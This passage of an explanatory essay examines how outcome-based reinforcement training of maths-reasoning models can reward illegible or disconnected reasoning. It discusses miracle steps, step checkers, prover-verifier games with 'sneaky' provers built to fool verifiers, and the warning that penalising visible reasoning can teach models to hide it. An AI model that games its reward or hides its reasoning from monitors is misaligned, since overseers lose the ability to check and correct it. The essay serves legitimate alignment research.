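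Stuhlmüller and Byun call process supervision "safety by construction". If people understand the role of each component and have reasons to expect it to fill that role, the system has less scope to game a measure of its results. They also see constant pressure to optimise the whole system for some measure, because this will almost always improve that measure, but it also erodes the separate meaning of the components.

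Applied to rejected steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Step supervision promised that someone had endorsed the reasoning that training rewards.
2. Overrides and abstention reward steps that nobody endorsed.
3. Training amplifies what it rewards.

So unendorsed reasoning spreads, and with it the opacity that step supervision was there to stop.

Stuhlmüller and Byun think people would probably be fine if most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of optimisation for outcomes. An override that applies to a few disputed steps might fit that description. Most mathematical training now relies on final answers alone, so it does not fit.

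### What checkers endorse

The first premise overstates what a checker's approval shows. Approval from a checker trained on success rates doesn't show that a step is valid, because the training labels record only whether continuations from that step reached the right answer. Checkers trained on human labels do assess validity, but a valid step can still be hard to follow.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether step scores track readability. They collected 84,396 solutions from 12 open models, cut each correct solution off at many points, and had a much weaker model finish it from there. A solution's "transfer utility" is how often the weaker model reached the right answer, averaged over the cut-off points. On the 1,761 problems that all 12 models solved, the average score from a step checker built by the Qwen team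 correlated at about −0.05 with transfer utility. Rewarding steps that this checker accepts would therefore give a model no particular reason to write solutions that a weaker reader can use.

People also differ from models in what they find easy. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked participants whether they could follow each step without confusion. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 3.46, summaries of it scored 4.54, and algorithm-generated reasoning that was correct by construction scored 4.84. A separate group of participants rated each kind.

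The second premise is true, but it doesn't show that rescued steps are opaque. A rescued step lacks the checker's endorsement but may still be easy to read, like the sign error in C or the valid set-up in D, which a checker might reject only because it is unusual. Abstention is more closely linked to illegibility, since a model may learn to write steps that the checker can't follow.

Ordinary GRPO rewards every step of a correct rollout without consulting a checker. If the trainer runs a checker on correct rollouts and then cancels the penalties, the model gets the same reward as under ordinary GRPO, but the trainer also gets a list of disputed steps. Rewards therefore get more scrutiny with this kind of override than in ordinary training. VPPO and VeriGate lack this advantage because neither runs its checker on correct rollouts.

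### When an unreadable style spreads

The third premise leaves out the payoff. Training compares rollouts, so a style spreads only if it earns more than the alternatives. Suppose a small share of rollouts use a private shorthand that nobody can read. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of the shorthand by e^δ, where δ is its average reward minus the average reward of plain prose:

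odds after n rounds = starting odds × e^(δn)

If shorthand solutions are right 70% of the time and plain ones 60%, δ is 0.1. If the shorthand starts at 5% of rollouts, its odds are 1 to 19, and it reaches half of them after ln(19)/0.1, or about 29, rounds. If both styles were equally accurate, δ would be zero and the share would stay near 5%, apart from chance.

A penalty larger than the accuracy gain reverses the trend. With a penalty of 0.15 on every shorthand rollout, δ becomes −0.05, and the share of shorthand rollouts falls to about 1.2% after 29 rounds. But the trainer then gives up the 10 points of accuracy that the shorthand would have added. Penalising visible reasoning can also teach a model to hide that reasoning instead of changing it, so letting every rejection stand could also make reasoning opaque.

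Average reward also explains how flawed reasoning could become rarer under ordinary GRPO in the PROF experiments, even though it received full reward whenever the final answer was correct. The argument that reasoning will become opaque therefore needs evidence that illegible or disconnected reasoning earns more reward on average.

### Answers that the written steps did not produce

Disconnected reasoning earns reward when a model can get the answer some other way. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "miracle step" for a correct expression that appears suddenly after invalid or irrelevant work. In one of its examples, a model must find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies a certain equation for all positive integers. The model tries two pairs, which fail. It then writes down the right pair, f(n)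 = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, checks only the case n = 1, and states that there are no other solutions.

Mang and colleagues classified the flaws in solutions that reached correct answers, using a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers. Of the 131 cases, 21 were miracle steps. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was performing an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero.

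They then had the model answer the same problems without writing any reasoning, and took its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was on this list for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the problems with other flaws. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random list of 64 would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers from its earlier training on text, but they say the link is only a correlation. The model may also know enough about a type of problem to narrow down the possible answers.

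A good step checker would reject a miracle step, and an override would then reverse that rejection and reward disconnected reasoning. But letting the rejection stand helps only if the checker detects the problem. Mang and colleagues tested how well one existing step checker detects solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and its F1 score was 0.38. Their own scorer, which compares a solution with a list of requirements written for that problem, reached 0.69.

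Mang and colleagues trained the same base model with this rubric score in place of the final-answer reward. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer derivations with more room for small slips. They also measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at an AIME 2024 problem had both a right answer and sound reasoning. This rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. If we count right answers alone, we calculate from their figures that success rose from 57.9% to 83.9%, so better reasoning did not reduce accuracy in this case.

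Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, graded the examples used to train the scorer, and judged the final solutions. A comparison with human judgments found no bias towards the rubric-trained model, but using one model for all three tasks still calls for some caution. Mang and colleagues also warn that their scorer stays fixed during training, so it may undervalue valid reasoning that the model being trained discovers later.

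Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured disconnection more directly. They cut a model's reasoning off at each point and recorded the probability that the model would then give its eventual answer. Their measure, causal importance, is the average difference between these probabilities and the probability after the full reasoning, calculated as a divergence between two probability distributions. If a model already gives its answer a 90% chance before it writes anything and a 95% chance at the end, its causal importance is close to zero. If the chance stays at 10% until the last line and then jumps to 95%, causal importance is about 0.43 with natural logarithms.

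A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is enough to infer an answer without the question. Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to guess it, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two guesses agree.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on final answers for 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal importance of its written reasoning fell on 19 kinds, and the reasoning's sufficiency fell on 17. On puzzles where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, averaging about five points higher. Where at least one ended up high, the model trained with reasoning scored 18 points higher. The written steps seem to have become disconnected from the answers mainly on puzzles where the model did not need them.

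Yu and colleagues never used a step checker, but final-answer training treats correct rollouts just as a full override does, so their results show what an override permits. They also show that a trainer can correct the problem. When Yu and colleagues added either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, both measures generally improved and accuracy stayed about the same. With the weights that worked best, though, a wrong answer with fully sufficient reasoning gets the same reward as a right answer with insufficient reasoning, so this reward does not guarantee that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one.

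### Legibility when only correctness counts

The classic evidence that training can reward illegible reasoning comes from OpenAI. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

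Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for legibility. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The sneaky solutions went into the verifier's next round of training, which made the verifier harder to fool.

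The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy for people to judge as the original model's. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training on correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method worked with a verifier about a thousandth the size of the prover, became unstable with one a ten-thousandth the size, and produced solutions that were hard to follow when the two were the same size.

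Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. A solver trains only for correct answers. A translator then keeps the solver's answer but rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the older game. They suggest that the older game may have done badly partly because its prover had no space to reason before writing its solution. They did not test the translations on people.

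Translation may make a solver's reasoning readable, but it doesn't close the gap between the written reasoning and how the solver reached its answer, and may widen it. The readable version is a new argument for an answer the solver had already reached in some other way. If the solver's own steps contained an error that didn't affect the answer, the translation could remove it without anyone noticing.

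Sullivan and Koller are more pessimistic. They prove that final-answer rewards place no limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, and that any limit on the drift also limits the reward the model can earn. This would mean that models cannot keep improving without becoming illegible.

The proof depends heavily on how Sullivan and Koller define drift. They measure it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's output, including the final answer, from human output, averaged over problems. This quantity grows without limit as a model stops producing things that people sometimes produce, including mistakes. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a model copies their solutions word for word but makes their mistakes less often. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the drift is 0.14. If it is wrong one time in a million, the drift is 1.06, although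 every solution is one that a person might have written. They acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, and they have not tested this result in experiments. The proof therefore doesn't show that readable reasoning must reduce accuracy.

Their experiments are more informative about legibility. They trained three small models on grade-school problems, either with final-answer rewards or on human-written solutions. Other models then read parts of the resulting solutions and tried to guess the answer. Solutions from the reward-trained Llama and Gemma models were harder to follow, but for Qwen there was almost no difference.

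Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after giving an answer, while the other two models had to discover new behaviour. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from three models and one dataset. But it fits the payoff account, because a model gains little from new language on problems it can already solve. Separate runs of Llama and Gemma also drifted in different directions, so a model trained in the same way may interpret another's reasoning poorly.

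Across the 12 models that Roytburg and colleagues studied, more accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked eleventh for transfer. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the four most accurate, ranked first, so high accuracy evidently does not rule out reasoning that weaker models can use.

Final-answer training can even make reasoning more legible. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined reports that reasoning becomes more informative about a model's internal computation early in such training. They found that the improvement depends strongly on the data, and that varied problems and instruction-following examples play an important role. A trainer who uses overrides therefore has to measure legibility rather than assume that it will decline or that it needs no attention.

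### Reading the model's internals instead

Someone might reply that written steps matter less if researchers can read a model's internal activity. Reading that activity would address disconnection most directly, because it could show that a model had settled on 14 before it wrote any algebra.

Interpretability tools would have to show reliably how a model reached its answer, which is a demanding standard. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes his team's move towards work that researchers can test on safety problems in today's models.

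A tool that passes such tests could provide a useful second check on rescued steps, but it would hardly justify ignoring the written reasoning. A person should look at cases where the two disagree. Both may be wrong even when they agree, so someone also has to check the tool's account of the model's internal activity.

### Second tests for rescued steps

A trainer could put a rescued step through a second test instead of giving it full reward or a penalty. The test should depend on which kind of opacity the trainer is worried about.

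| Second test | Illegible reasoning | Disconnected reasoning | Unexamined rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced credit | Slows its spread if the checker rejects it | Slows its spread if the checker rejects it | No help |
| Formal version | No help | No help | Shows whether the step is valid |
| Use by another model | Detects steps that other models cannot use | Little help | Shows whether the step is useful |
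| Logged random audits | Measures it if auditors record what they cannot follow | Needs an extra probe | Measures how often training rewards flaws |

**Reduced credit** is the easiest option to implement. A correct rollout with a rescued step earns, say, 0.8 instead of 1. The shorthand from before is right 70% of the time, and plain prose is right 60% of the time. If the checker rejects something in every shorthand rollout, the shorthand earns 0.56 on average and plain prose earns 0.60, so training eliminates the shorthand. Any credit below 6/7, or about 0.86, has this effect.

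The same discount fails on harder problems. If the shorthand is right 20% of the time and plain prose 10%, the shorthand still earns an average of 0.16 against 0.10, and the credit would have to fall below one half for prose to earn more. Valid but unfamiliar methods also matter most on hard problems, and a discount that steep would suppress them too, unless they raised accuracy by even more. With GRPO, the trainer should apply the discount to the advantage after dividing by the standard deviation, because that division could otherwise magnify the discount.

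A formal version of a rescued step can settle whether the step is valid. As with Lean proofs used as a final check, the proof assistant has to verify the right statement. A formal proof that x = 14 would not show that the disputed step in rollout C is valid. The trainer needs a formal version of that step, which infers 5x = 6x + 14 from 5x = 2(3x − 7). This inference is invalid. When x is 14, both sides of the first equation equal 70, but the second would require 70 to equal 98. The set-up in D would pass, because 2k/5k does equal 2/5 and the condition on the denominator does give 5k = 3(2k) − 7.

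A formal version of a step helps the trainer know what training has rewarded, but it doesn't make the original text readable or show that the step influenced the answer. Someone or something must also translate the step faithfully, and many steps outside mathematics have no formal version.

**Use by another model** tests whether a step helps a reader other than its author. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning via Transfer*, built this into training. They cut each solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gave the first part to a smaller, fixed model, the receiver. The reward is

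R = 0.1 × (own answer right) + 1.0 × (receiver's answer right) + a reward for correct formatting

They compared this with training on final answers alone, starting both from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last two columns give the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, final answers only | Accuracy, with transfer reward | Most common answer, final answers only | Most common answer, with transfer reward |
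|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8% | 53.5% | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.6% | 14.8% | 18.9% | 21.1% |

The extra model added only about 7% to the computation per training step. Under final-answer training, the receiver's success also dropped late in training while the trained model's accuracy held steady, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this drop.

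The effect of the transfer reward depends on the choice of models. With a Llama receiver, the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 74.0%, below the 76.2% it reached when trained on final answers alone. When Lee and colleagues trained a Llama model, the transfer reward lowered its accuracy from 50.0% to 45.0%, though it raised the accuracy of its most common answer from 59.8% to 63.4%.

Their reward also differs greatly from an override because, leaving formatting aside, a wrong solution whose opening helps the receiver earns ten times as much for correctness as a right solution whose opening does not. To use the idea as a second test, a trainer would keep the final-answer check as the main test and give a rescued step full credit only if the receiver succeeds at least as often after the step as before it.

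The test would catch private shorthand, since a separate model is unlikely to share it. It would also reject D's valid set-up if the receiver could not continue from it. An unsupported claim that the answer is 14 would pass easily, so the trainer should remove stated answers before the receiver sees the text. When Roytburg and colleagues excluded the parts of solutions where the right answer had already appeared, their ranking of models stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84.

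It is uncertain how far the test's results apply to human readers. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. Roytburg and colleagues found that transfer utility predicted how precisely weak models could flag wrong solutions in mathematics, with correlations of about 0.9. But while a weak reader can check arithmetic line by line, it can't check a fact it doesn't know. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once they accounted for length, and the correlation was negative for wrong solutions that the models had produced themselves, rather than ones with an inserted error.

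**Logged random audits** address unexamined rewards most directly. The training program records every rescued step, why it was rejected and how much credit it received. A person or a stronger checker then examines a random sample. If 59 audits all come back clean, the trainer can have 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of rescued steps are flawed, because a flaw rate of 5% or more would produce that result with a probability of at most 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. If one audit finds a flaw, the trainer needs 93 audits in total, with no other flaws, for the same confidence. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 clean audits.

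These figures assume that the auditor never misses a flaw. If the auditor catches 60% of flaws, 59 clean audits show only that the rate is below about 8%, and it takes 99 to show that it is below 5%. The sample also has to be recent, because the model keeps changing. The trainer should sample familiar and unfamiliar methods separately.

A sample with no flawed steps is unlikely if rejections are even moderately reliable. In the physics study, about 22% of the checkers' rejections of correct solutions were justified. At that rate, 59 audits would find about 13 flawed steps, and the trainer could conclude that the true rate is probably between 11% and 33%. That is precise enough to decide whether full credit is too generous. Getting this information also requires running the checker on correct rollouts, which VPPO avoids.

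Auditors can also mark steps they cannot follow, even when a formal version shows that the steps are valid. If the share of marked steps rose during training, that would be a direct sign that the reasoning was becoming harder to follow.

A clear and valid step may still have had no effect on the answer, so detecting disconnection requires a further test. The auditor can cut the solution off just before and just after the rescued step, as Yu and colleagues do throughout a solution, and compare how likely the model is to give its final answer from each point. If the model was already very likely to answer 14 after C's second line, the sign errors played little part in producing that answer.
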